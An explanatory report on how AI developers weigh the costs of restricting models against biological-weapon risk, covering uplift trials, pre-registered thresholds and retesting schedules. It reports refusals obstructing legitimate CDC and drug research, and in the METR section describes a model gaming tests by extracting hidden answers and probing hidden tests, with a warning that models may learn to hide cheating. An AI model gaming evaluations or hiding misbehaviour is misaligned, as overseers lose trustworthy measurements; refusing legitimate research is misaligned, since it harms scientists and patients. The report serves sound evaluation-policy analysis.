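Other refusals may have done more harm because they came during an emergency, when even a few days without a good tool could matter. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

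The largest costs may come from delayed research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using the company's models for early steps in drug development, but notes that Anthropic was still blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year and a restriction delays it by 12 months, the cost is almost $9 billion at Righetti's value for a life. However, Anthropic says that many aspects of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on scientific capabilities, so a month without the best model probably delays a drug by much less than a month.

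None of these sources gives a dollar figure for the total cost of a restriction. The $1 billion and $10 billion in the table are guesses, and probably less well founded than the estimate of harm.

#### Trusted access

Developers have tried to reduce these costs by giving vetted scientists fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only to approved users. Life-science researchers can apply for access to advanced capabilities through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

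OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions with existing OpenAI service agreements. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. In the UK, a new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. Google DeepMind also plans to provide trusted access to its models through the lab.

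Trusted access can lower C without lowering r much if few of the approved users are dangerous. It works best for people at established institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory without a contract may lose as much from the restrictions but find it harder to qualify.

Vetting also cannot settle every doubtful case. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. A developer that blocks a user may not know whether it prevented harm or obstructed useful research.

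#### Choosing how much to restrict

Because developers can choose between weaker and stronger restrictions, they should apply the rule to each increase in strength. Suppose a narrow classifier would prevent 40% of a $100 billion harm for $1 billion a year, and a broad one would prevent 50% for $10 billion. The narrow classifier is worth its cost if the probability of danger is above 2.5%. Replacing it with the broad one would prevent another 10% of the harm but cost $9 billion more, so the switch is worthwhile only if the probability is above 90%.

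Safeguards can improve without making a model much less useful for harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026 and found that its refusal rate for dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since their first test, while its answers to harmless questions had hardly changed. METR expects developers who deploy safeguards early to reduce false positives through testing and customer feedback. This is a reason to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent.

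### Hosted models and released weights

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change the model's safeguards at any time. The change in Gemini 3.1 Pro happened after release. Safeguards can also weaken. GPT-5.5's refusal rate for dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% between the same two rounds of tests.

If a later trial shows that a hosted model is dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards. METR thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. It does not extend this argument to irreversible releases, intolerably high stakes, or long gaps between trials.

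Developers who publish a model's weights lose this option. If a trial later found that Reflection's Beam gave dangerous uplift, for example, Reflection could stop distributing the weights but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

Releasing a hosted model is only partly reversible, however. A company can't take back advice the model has already given, and a user who has learned a technique no longer needs the model. The company also needs a safeguard ready, and METR estimates that recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts work only after a bad test result may have to withdraw the model or leave it available without the safeguard for months.

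Restriction can have irreversible effects too. A company can loosen a classifier within weeks, but this does not help a patient who died while the restriction delayed a treatment. The two errors differ in the size of the worst outcome, which is usually much larger for a dangerous release.

### When to wait for another trial

Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much it would improve a decision. In the starting example, a developer who puts the probability of danger at 10% restricts the model, with a 90% chance that the restriction is unnecessary. Knowing whether the model is dangerous would save the developer $1 billion a year if it is safe, so the information would be worth an average of $0.9 billion a year, compared with the $1.9 million that Active Site's trial cost.

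A real trial is worth less because it can give the wrong answer. With 36% power, a null result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 6.8%. This is still above the 2% threshold, so the developer would restrict the model whatever the result, and the trial would have no value for this decision. With 90% power, a null result would lower the probability to 1.1%, and the developer could release the model. The trial would then be worth about $0.39 billion a year, after allowing for the dangerous models it would miss. It would need roughly 1,000 participants to have that much power to detect a doubling of the odds.

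The evidence lag reduces the result's value further. If the result takes eight months to arrive and the developer replaces the model after a year, the result can improve only four months of decisions. In the example, it would still be worth about $130 million, many times the cost of Active Site's trial.

The developer of a hosted model can usually run a trial without delaying the release until it is finished. The developer can follow the rule for now and change the safeguards when the result arrives. If the probability of danger is below 2% in the example, the loss from waiting is greater than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the probability is above 2%, the developer can release the model with safeguards.

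Released weights are different because the developer can't correct a mistake. Suppose the weights would remain useful for three years, and a trial that would settle the question takes six months. With the same annual figures, the delay costs $0.5 billion, while releasing a dangerous model would cause $150 billion of harm over three years that withholding it would have prevented. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 0.3%, one-sixth of the threshold for a hosted model.

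This calculation overstates the case for waiting if the trial is unlikely to give a clear answer, because the developer may then face the same choice six months later. It also assumes that nobody else releases an equally capable model in the meantime. If somebody did, withholding the weights would prevent much less harm.

### The dispute over precaution

People who favour precaution argue that the two errors are not comparable, because a developer can correct over-restriction, as Anthropic partly did with Fable 5, but nobody can undo an epidemic that has killed millions. Societies can absorb many moderate losses over time, but one very large loss may do lasting damage that averages do not capture. On this view, a developer should restrict a model even when the restriction is expected to prevent somewhat less harm than it causes.

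The expected-loss rule already accounts for the size of the harm, and irreversibility can lower the threshold, as in the calculation for released model weights. Precaution going beyond this rule means giving catastrophes extra weight. If a developer counts each dollar of catastrophic harm as two, the threshold in the starting example falls from 2% to 1%. Stating the weight openly is better than appealing to precaution in general, because others can then argue about whether it is reasonable.

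#### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Critics object that this reasoning can justify any restriction. If the possible harm is $100 trillion, a restriction that costs $1 billion and prevents half of it is worth its cost when the probability of danger is above one in 50,000. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is one in 50,000 or one in five million, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster can justify a restriction. The same reasoning can be used against restrictions, since blocking biological research has some tiny probability of preventing scientists from stopping a natural pandemic.

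This is a good reason not to act on a disaster that is merely conceivable. A developer can require evidence for each step between the model and the harm, and apply the same standard to the dangers of restriction. But the probabilities in biology are not that small. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. Righetti's 1% annual chance of an epidemic is comparable to that of a once-in-a-century flood, which governments routinely prepare for.

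The case for restriction also does not depend only on the most extreme epidemics. Most of the estimates Righetti reviewed put the average death toll between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4–1.1 million. If H falls in proportion, the threshold in the starting example rises from 2% to between 5% and 8%. A developer who puts the probability of danger at 10% would still restrict the model.

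#### Guesswork about the harm

H is very uncertain, as critics say. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths after AI passes his two tests runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model and arrived at similar medians, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. But they had already read his draft, which may have influenced them. Some of their ranges for individual inputs also did not overlap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

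A developer often does not need a precise estimate of the harm. It can calculate how large the harm must be to justify restriction, which is C/(pr), where C is the cost of the restriction, p is the probability of danger and r is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents. If the probability is 10%, the safeguard prevents half of the harm and the cost is $1 billion, the threshold is $20 billion a year, or about 2,300 deaths. Most, but not all, of Righetti's range is above this. If the restriction costs $10 billion, the harm would have to exceed $200 billion, twice his central estimate.

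Uncertainty about the harm, H, is therefore a weak objection to cheap safeguards but a serious objection to expensive restrictions. It also does not favour release by default, because a company that releases a model without restrictions on the grounds that nobody knows H is acting as if H were below C/(pr), which is also a guess.

#### Costs to people who do not decide

The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them. When a company restricts a model, much of the loss falls on scientists and on patients who may never learn that a treatment could have come sooner. The company may care too little about them, because the public would blame it for an attack but hardly for delaying a drug that nobody has heard of.

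People who would die in an epidemic have no say in the company's decision either, and many of them have never used AI. A scientist who is refused help can often apply for access or use another model, but the victims of an epidemic have no comparable choice. Companies also have a financial reason to release models too freely, since they earn the revenue while the public bears most of the harm. It is hard to say whether this bias is stronger than the bias toward restricting too much, and the answer probably differs between companies.

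This objection is a strong argument against letting the company alone estimate C, though it does not show that precaution is wrong. Outsiders can already check part of the estimate. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that shows how often models refuse dangerous questions and how often they answer harmless ones. It cannot show how much work the refusals delayed or who went without help. To estimate that, developers would have to ask the scientists whose requests their safeguards block.

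## Fixing the threshold and the response before the result

The expected-loss rule needs estimates of the danger, the harm and the loss from restriction, and a company can adjust all three. If it makes them after a trial, with a launch date already announced, it can probably find defensible values that favour release. A safety team that wants a restriction can likewise find values that favour one. Both have less room to do so if they agree before the trial which results will lead to which actions.

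### What a criterion has to settle

To turn a threshold such as "significantly help" into a usable criterion, a company has to choose the actor, the task and the comparison group, all of which affect how much uplift a study will find. It also has to choose one endpoint to base the conclusion on and a numerical margin on a stated scale. It has to specify the analysis in advance, including the confidence level and how it will treat dropouts, refusals and cheating.

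The company then has to say what it will do after each possible result. Deciding what to do if the confidence interval straddles the margin is harder and more important than deciding what to do if the trial shows uplift above the margin or rules it out. The interval in the Active Site result straddles a margin of two. A company that had promised only to restrict a model if a trial showed a doubling, and to release it if a trial excluded one, would have had no plan for this result.

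*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers most of these choices. It recommends fixing a single primary outcome and a threshold for practical significance before the experiment, and considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect. But none of its 33 guidelines recommends agreeing beforehand on how to respond to an inconclusive result. Researchers rarely control what a company does with their findings, so the company has to add that part itself.

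### An example with three branches

The table sets out one complete criterion for a model that a company plans to host on its own computers. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Actor | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience who use chatbots every week |
| Task | Practical work like that in the Active Site trial, over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory |
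| Comparison | 150 people with the internet and the named model without safeguards, and 150 with the internet alone, assigned at random |
| Endpoint | Reaching a stated stage of the work that about half of an internet-only pilot group reached |
| Margin | A doubling of the odds of reaching that stage, for example from 50% to 67% |
| Analysis | Odds ratio with a 90% interval, counting dropouts as failures |
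| **Exceeded:** the whole interval is above two | Access for vetted users only, with full safeguards |
| **Excluded:** the whole interval is below two | General release with ordinary monitoring |
| **Inconclusive:** the interval includes two | General release with classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, no release of weights, and a larger trial within six months. If that trial does not start on time, the company treats the margin as exceeded |
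| Failed trial | If more than a quarter of either group drops out, or more than a tenth of the internet group uses AI, the inconclusive branch applies |
| Expiry | Twelve months after registration |

Suppose 75 of the 150 people in the internet group reach the endpoint. If 86 or fewer people in the model group reach it, the trial rules out a doubling of the odds. If 113 or more do, the trial shows that the model more than doubles them. Any number from 87 to 112 is inconclusive, even if the difference between the groups is statistically significant. With 93 successes, for example, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 2.4, so the model almost certainly helps but may not double the odds.

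The next table gives the approximate probability of each branch.

| True effect of the model on the odds | Excluded | Inconclusive | Exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 9% | Less than 1% |
| 1.5 times | 34% | 66% | Less than 1% |
| Twofold | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Threefold | Less than 1% | 51% | 49% |

This trial would probably be inconclusive for any model that gives moderate help, even with twice as many participants as Active Site had and a much more informative endpoint. For such models, the company's response to an inconclusive result is in effect its policy. That response deserves at least as much thought as the responses to the other two results, and the company can use the expected-loss rule to choose it.

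### What Active Site registered, and when

Pre-registration prevents researchers from quietly replacing their planned outcome with one whose result they prefer. It works only if readers can see what changed and when. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives enough detail to trace these changes for the Active Site trial. Unblinding is when the researchers learned which participants were in which group.

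| Time | Registration or change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | Registered the trial on the public registry AsPredicted | |
| Day 2 | Let participants move on from the warm-up task with twice the permitted error | Few had passed |
| Before the first cloning sample | Lowered the amount of DNA required for the cloning milestone fivefold | The supplied kits could not produce more |
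| After the start, before unblinding | Registered the full analysis plan, with a different statistical test | Too few successes for the original test |
| After the study, before unblinding | Lowered the concentration of virus required for success fivefold | Participants had received too little starting material |
| After the planned analysis | Added the Bayesian analysis of all five tasks | Too few successes for precise estimates |

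The change to the virus threshold is the most important of these because virus production is one of the three tasks in the primary endpoint. Active Site set the new level to match what its own staff could achieve. The researchers making the change could have worked out how many participants would pass under each threshold, but not how many of those passing had used language models, so they could not know whether a lower threshold would make uplift look larger or smaller.

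The same change would have been much harder to trust after unblinding. In both virus production and cloning, final success and the milestone suggested different conclusions about whether models helped. Someone who had seen the results could have chosen between these two reasonable criteria for each task and reported that models helped with either task, both or neither.

Changing the statistical test did not change the conclusion. The original test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 on the primary endpoint, and the one Active Site used gave 0.76. The researchers registered the new test before they could calculate either figure, so readers can be confident that they did not choose it for its result.

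Even researchers who don't know which group each participant is in can make a task so hard that almost nobody succeeds, which leaves the result inconclusive, or so easy that almost everybody does, which hides any uplift. Lowering the required amount of virus also changes what success means, so anyone who had set a margin for the old threshold would need to reconsider it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers who change a metric during a study report the results under both versions. The main results of the Active Site trial use only the lowered threshold. The original, stricter threshold could not have produced more than the nine successes observed, so the estimate would have been no more precise.

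Fixing the analysis in advance matters even more for a margin test than for an ordinary test. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in which other researchers reanalysed data from published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the same qualitative conclusion 74% of the time, but closely matched the original numerical estimate only 34% of the time. A margin test depends on the numerical estimate, so two competent analysts could agree that a model helps somewhat and still disagree about whether the trial rules out a doubling.

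Active Site's registration had no margin because the trial tested for any uplift at all. No developer had publicly tied a decision to the result, either. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a null result on the core tasks and a "positive trend" in intermediate steps. Readers know from the registration that the core tasks were the main test, but they still have to decide for themselves what a developer should do about the two findings.

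### Amazon's Threshold Exceedance Criteria

In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which attempts to turn the wording of company thresholds into a measurable rule. They applied the rule to an unnamed pre-release model in the fields of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants only wrote plans, which nobody carried out.

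The criteria fall into three groups:

- **Participants.** Each field has a minimum and a maximum level of training. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice, and people with more training because they may not need it. The nuclear field had no minimum.
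- **Scope of the threat.** The plans had to cover the main stages of an attack, from acquiring materials to avoiding detection, and the scenarios had to involve weapons capable of causing at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, participants planned to obtain and smuggle material.
- **Capability of the model.** The main criterion is "material uplift" over public tools. Three others cover whether the model gives expert-level instruction, whether it gives practical technical instructions at all, and whether the resulting plans are reliable enough to work.

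#### Three groups of participants

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable participants, and divided them into three groups in each field. A control group wrote plans with only the internet, and a treatment group wrote plans with the model from the start. A crossover group wrote plans with only the internet on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. First-day sessions lasted six hours and second-day sessions four. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had the model, and each plan received four to six assessments.

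The researchers used this design to estimate two kinds of uplift. For generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, they compared the treatment group with everyone who had only the internet on the first day. For revisionist uplift, the model's help in improving an existing plan, they compared the crossover group's two versions.

In the second comparison, the crossover group had four more hours and a fresh look at its work, and no group revised its plans without the model. People usually improve a draft when they return to it, so some of the measured revisionist uplift may not come from AI. The generative comparison does not have this problem, because both sides had the same amount of time.

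#### The decision rule

Experts scored plans on measures such as technical accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The model meets the criterion for material uplift if the improvement on at least one measure is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for multiple comparisons, and is at least 10% of the measure's range. These conditions must hold for both generative and revisionist uplift, which guards against the weakness in the crossover comparison.

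The other criteria have numerical thresholds too. At least 10% of the rated output must reach expert level, and more than 70% of the model-assisted plans must draw on at least one technical instruction from the model. For reliability, the researchers compared experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. For example, about 55% of 387 known chemical plots led to the use of a chemical agent and about 3% to at least 100 casualties, so those rates are the thresholds for chemical plans. The paper counts overall uplift as established only if the model meets all the capability criteria.

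The table gives the results, with the reliability thresholds in brackets.

| Field | Crossover, control and treatment groups | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Likelihood of delivering the weapon or material | Likelihood of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45, 47, 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45, 45, 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43, 42, 35 | **Yes** | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
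| Nuclear | 45, 44, 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

(The group sizes add up to 531, slightly more than the paper's total.)

Only the radiological field met every criterion. In the chemical field, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the science. Between 96% and 98% of the plans in each field met the criterion for technical instructions, so it did not distinguish between fields.

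Amazon then updated its content moderation system and added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified. The paper reports that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test under the same framework, but gives no sample sizes or scores for that test.

#### What the rule leaves open

The reliability criterion is less informative than its precise percentages make it seem. The researchers applied it only to plans written with the model, so plans written with the internet alone might also have passed. The thresholds also differ between fields because they reflect how often past plotters succeeded. Radiological plans passed with a 23% likelihood of delivery, far below the 55% threshold for chemical plans. The radiological threshold is based on three successes in 42 plots.

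A larger problem is that the rule doesn't allow for an inconclusive result. A field without confirmed uplift gets a "no", whether the study ruled out a ten-point improvement or merely failed to find one. If the model truly raises a score by exactly ten points, the measured improvement will fall below ten about half the time, and the study will then find no material uplift on that measure. Correcting for multiple comparisons and requiring the model to pass in both comparisons make a miss even more likely, although the model can qualify on any of several measures.

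In biology, the generative comparison had 49 people with the model and 90 without. Assuming scores typically varied by 20 points between participants, a simple test would detect a true ten-point improvement about 80% of the time. Correcting for 20 comparisons, also an assumed number, would lower that to about 40%. The "no" for biology is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the "yes" for radiology is of danger.

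In effect, the rule places the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is dangerous. Amazon seems to have been more cautious than the rule requires, since according to the paper it introduced mitigations where findings "met or approached" the thresholds. This is a sensible response to a near miss, but because it is not part of the published rule, a company that wanted to release the model sooner could have followed the same rule and done nothing about the near misses.

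The paper describes its criteria as pre-specified but cites no public registration. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the criteria were set before the results, which they do not have to do for most of Active Site's choices.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A company can fix the endpoint and the margin and still leave the result open if it hasn't decided how to score unexpected behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

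METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the affected attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

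Suppose a developer had promised to act if the time horizon reached 100 hours. Counting cheating as failure would rule out a horizon that long, since the interval ends at 40 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts would make the result inconclusive. Counting cheating as success would put the estimate far above the threshold, though METR does not consider its tasks reliable at that length. The developer could therefore reach any of the three outcomes by choosing how to count cheating, without changing the data or the threshold.

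None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. It reported the result of that rule but declined to rely on it, saying that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

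This was probably a better judgement than accepting 11.3 hours at face value, but another evaluator could have weighed the evidence differently. A more complete criterion would also have stated how much cheating makes the measurement invalid, what other evidence then counts, and what the developer does in the meantime. A cautious version would count a model as below a threshold only if it stays below it under every reasonable scoring rule. Under that criterion, GPT-5.6 Sol's result would have been inconclusive.

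The cautious version gives developers a reason to train models not to cheat, which is mostly desirable. But the training may produce models that cheat less visibly. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. So an evaluator should not treat a fall in detected cheating as proof that the scores have become reliable.

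### The case for and against fixed criteria

Commercial and safety staff can argue about the margin on its merits before a trial, because nobody yet knows whether the result will delay a product. Afterwards, they know which margin would suit them, and the cost of a delay is immediate and easy to calculate, while the harm it might prevent remains uncertain. A company that decides in advance is less exposed to this pressure.

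Fixed criteria also limit the choice of analysis. With three ways of scoring cheating, two ways of handling dropouts and two scales for the margin, a developer has 12 analyses to choose from. Each may be defensible on its own, but if the developer chooses one after seeing all 12 results, it is not good evidence.

Predictability is a more practical benefit. Engineers may need months to build a classifier, so they have to know early which results would require one. Customers can plan for the possibility of restricted access. Outsiders can check whether the company did what it said it would, which they cannot do if the company only promises to consider the evidence carefully.

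#### Setting thresholds in ignorance

Critics can reply that companies would be fixing numbers before they know enough to choose them. Active Site's planners expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If a company had relied on that estimate and set a margin of ten percentage points, it would have thought it was allowing the success rate to rise by about half. In fact, that margin would have allowed the rate to rise to about two and a half times the actual 6.6%. Asking experts would not reliably have prevented this, since the estimates of virologists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were even further off.

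Much of this problem is manageable. The company can express the margin as an odds ratio, which depends less on the base rate, and run a larger pilot. Researchers can also correct some mistakes without unblinding. The total number of successes across groups can show that a trial has too little power, as it would have in the Active Site trial. Researchers can then extend the trial or change its endpoint through a dated amendment, so readers can see that the researchers did not know which group was ahead.

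Amendments do not help with the more basic question of how much uplift is dangerous. Nobody knows whether a doubling of novices' success is the right margin. Postponing the choice would not resolve this uncertainty, and it would let the company choose once it knows which answer it would prefer. Publishing a margin also lets outsiders criticise it before anyone relies on it.

#### Gaming the measure

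A developer that knows the criterion can try to meet it without making the model safe. It could choose an endpoint that 95% of people reach with the internet alone. The ratio of success rates could then not exceed about 1.05, so the trial would rule out a doubling no matter how helpful the model was. The developer could also train the model to refuse the test scenarios but not similar ones. There is no evidence that Amazon did this, but if its follow-up test reused the earlier scenarios, the result cannot rule out an improvement limited to those scenarios.

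Outside adjudicators can make both tactics harder by approving the endpoint before the trial and keeping some scenarios secret until the final test. In the Active Site trial, an independent three-person committee decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in the secondary analysis, without knowing which group each participant was in. Companies could give a similar committee the wider task of deciding which branch of the criterion applies.

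The committee would also need the right to publish its decision. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A committee that needs the company's approval to publish can improve the company's decision but can't assure the public that the company followed its criterion.

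#### Rigidity

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is also a good reason not to follow rules mechanically. If METR had been required to accept its standard figure, it would have given readers a number it did not believe. No criterion can anticipate every way a test may go wrong, and a company that strictly follows a bad one may release a dangerous model or restrict a safe one.

Conditions for declaring a test invalid solve part of this problem, but dated amendments are harder to use in automated tests than in trials. Active Site's researchers could change a threshold without knowing whom the change favoured. An evaluator who runs a benchmark usually sees the score straight away, and so makes any later change to the scoring knowing the result. Evaluators could partly make up for this by asking someone to classify suspected cheating without seeing how each decision affects the final estimate.

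Companies can also let their own staff depart from the criterion to make the response stricter, but require outside approval to make it looser. This favours over-restriction, but the company bears some of the resulting harm itself through lost revenue, so it already has a reason not to tighten restrictions lightly.

Criteria also become outdated, and the Threshold Exceedance Criteria paper predicts that its scoring guides, thresholds and scenarios will need recalibration as models improve. An expiry date forces a review at a time the company chose before it knew the result. If the company has not agreed on a replacement by then, the inconclusive branch should apply, so that the company can't keep a convenient old criterion by neglecting to update it. A company can still rewrite its criterion early or abandon it, as companies have done with other safety commitments. Public registration can't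 prevent this, but it lets anyone compare the two versions and see whether the change came before or after the result.

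## When to test again and how to read repeated results

A company whose criterion has an expiry date must eventually test again, but models can change a lot before then. The company can also start a new test when a model's capability or training compute has grown by a set amount, or when an event changes the risk. It then has to interpret a series of results from different models, which is harder than interpreting a single trial.

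### Calendar, capability and events

A calendar rule is easy for outsiders to check because they only need to know whether the company tested by the date. Its main drawback is that it can rush the testers. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic reports that it finished one round three days late to improve its elicitation, and that some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

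A capability trigger follows the pace of development instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required comprehensive testing of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as computing power, so tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency increases it ninefold. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it quadruples in about 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one, it quadruples in about 3.8 months, and the same policy requires testing twice as often.

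Some capability gains need little compute, so compute is a poor measure of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore also required testing after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

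A model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it, because outside programmers may build better tools around it or users may fine-tune it. An incident may also reveal an ability that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for assessments after release that draw on monitoring and incident investigations. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. These conditions would work as triggers if the company promised to test again whenever one occurred. But somebody has to notice the event, and a developer that has published a model's weights may never learn what others have done with them. Testing in response to an attack would also be too late to prevent that attack.

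An inconclusive result is also a good reason to test again. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. After further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. The second answer took 25 days, whereas a laboratory trial started on 7 August would still have had a month of sessions left.

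### What the companies require now

| Company | By the calendar | When a model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | A separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
| OpenAI | "Periodic deeper dives", with no fixed interval | Evaluations during development and before deployment, with a safety review before each new stage |
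| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval | A new assessment if an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so the published evidence on an existing model can be about seven months old before Anthropic has to renew it. A separate 30-day deadline for analysis starts when Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater, so a slow decision delays the analysis. This deadline covers models that could carry out sabotage or automate research, but it does not cover biological weapons.

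OpenAI relies on quick evaluations that it can run on every model, and uses deeper studies to check them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. This works well for new models, but a model already deployed externally has no later stage to trigger another review. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

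In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version replaces this schedule with the rule in the table. The company also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level as a safety buffer.

None of the three companies commits to repeating human trials at fixed intervals. In his account for METR, Luca Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Developers would still run benchmarks on every release, and each trial would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what novices can do. If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, two a year would cost $3.8 million, which Righetti suggests AI companies could pay jointly. For a period that required constant evidence, he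 can imagine a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

### How long a dangerous model can go unnoticed

Even if a model is tested twice a year, it can be dangerous for a long time before anyone finds out. The unprotected interval is the time from when the model crosses a threshold until a test result reveals it.

Suppose researchers start a trial every T months, and each result arrives L months after the trial starts. If a new model crosses the threshold at a random time between two trials, the next trial starts T/2 months later on average and T months later at most. The unprotected interval is therefore T/2 + L months on average and T + L months at most.

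This assumes that the trial detects the danger. If each trial misses it with probability b, researchers need 1/(1 − b) trials on average to find it. The formula already counts one of these, which leaves b/(1 − b) further trials, each T months after the one before:

average unprotected interval = T/2 + L + T × b/(1 − b)

If trials ran every six months, had Active Site's lag of 7.8 months, and never missed the capability, the interval would average 10.8 months and be at most 13.8. The next table uses the Active Site trial's actual power.

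| Danger to detect | Power of each trial | Added by missed detections | Average unprotected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a perfect trial | 100% | None | 10.8 months |
| Threefold odds of success | 73% | 2.2 months | 13.0 months |
| Twofold odds of success | 36% | 10.7 months | 21.5 months |

With 36% power there is no longer a maximum. About one time in six, four trials in a row would miss the doubling.

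The formula assumes the trials are independent and uplift stays constant. If every trial uses an endpoint the model does not affect, they will all miss the danger for the same reason, and the interval will be longer. If models keep improving, later trials will be more likely to detect the danger. For example, if the odds have doubled by the first trial and tripled by the second, the average interval falls from 21.5 months to about 16. The public is also less exposed than these figures suggest if the company introduced safeguards before it had the result.

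The formula can also help to judge Anthropic's change from testing every three months to every six. Ignoring the lag, a careful test that never missed the danger would find it after three months on average if run every six months. Even if testing every three months meant rushing, it would find the danger sooner on average unless the tests missed it more than a third of the time. The longer interval may still be justified because it leaves time to develop better tests.

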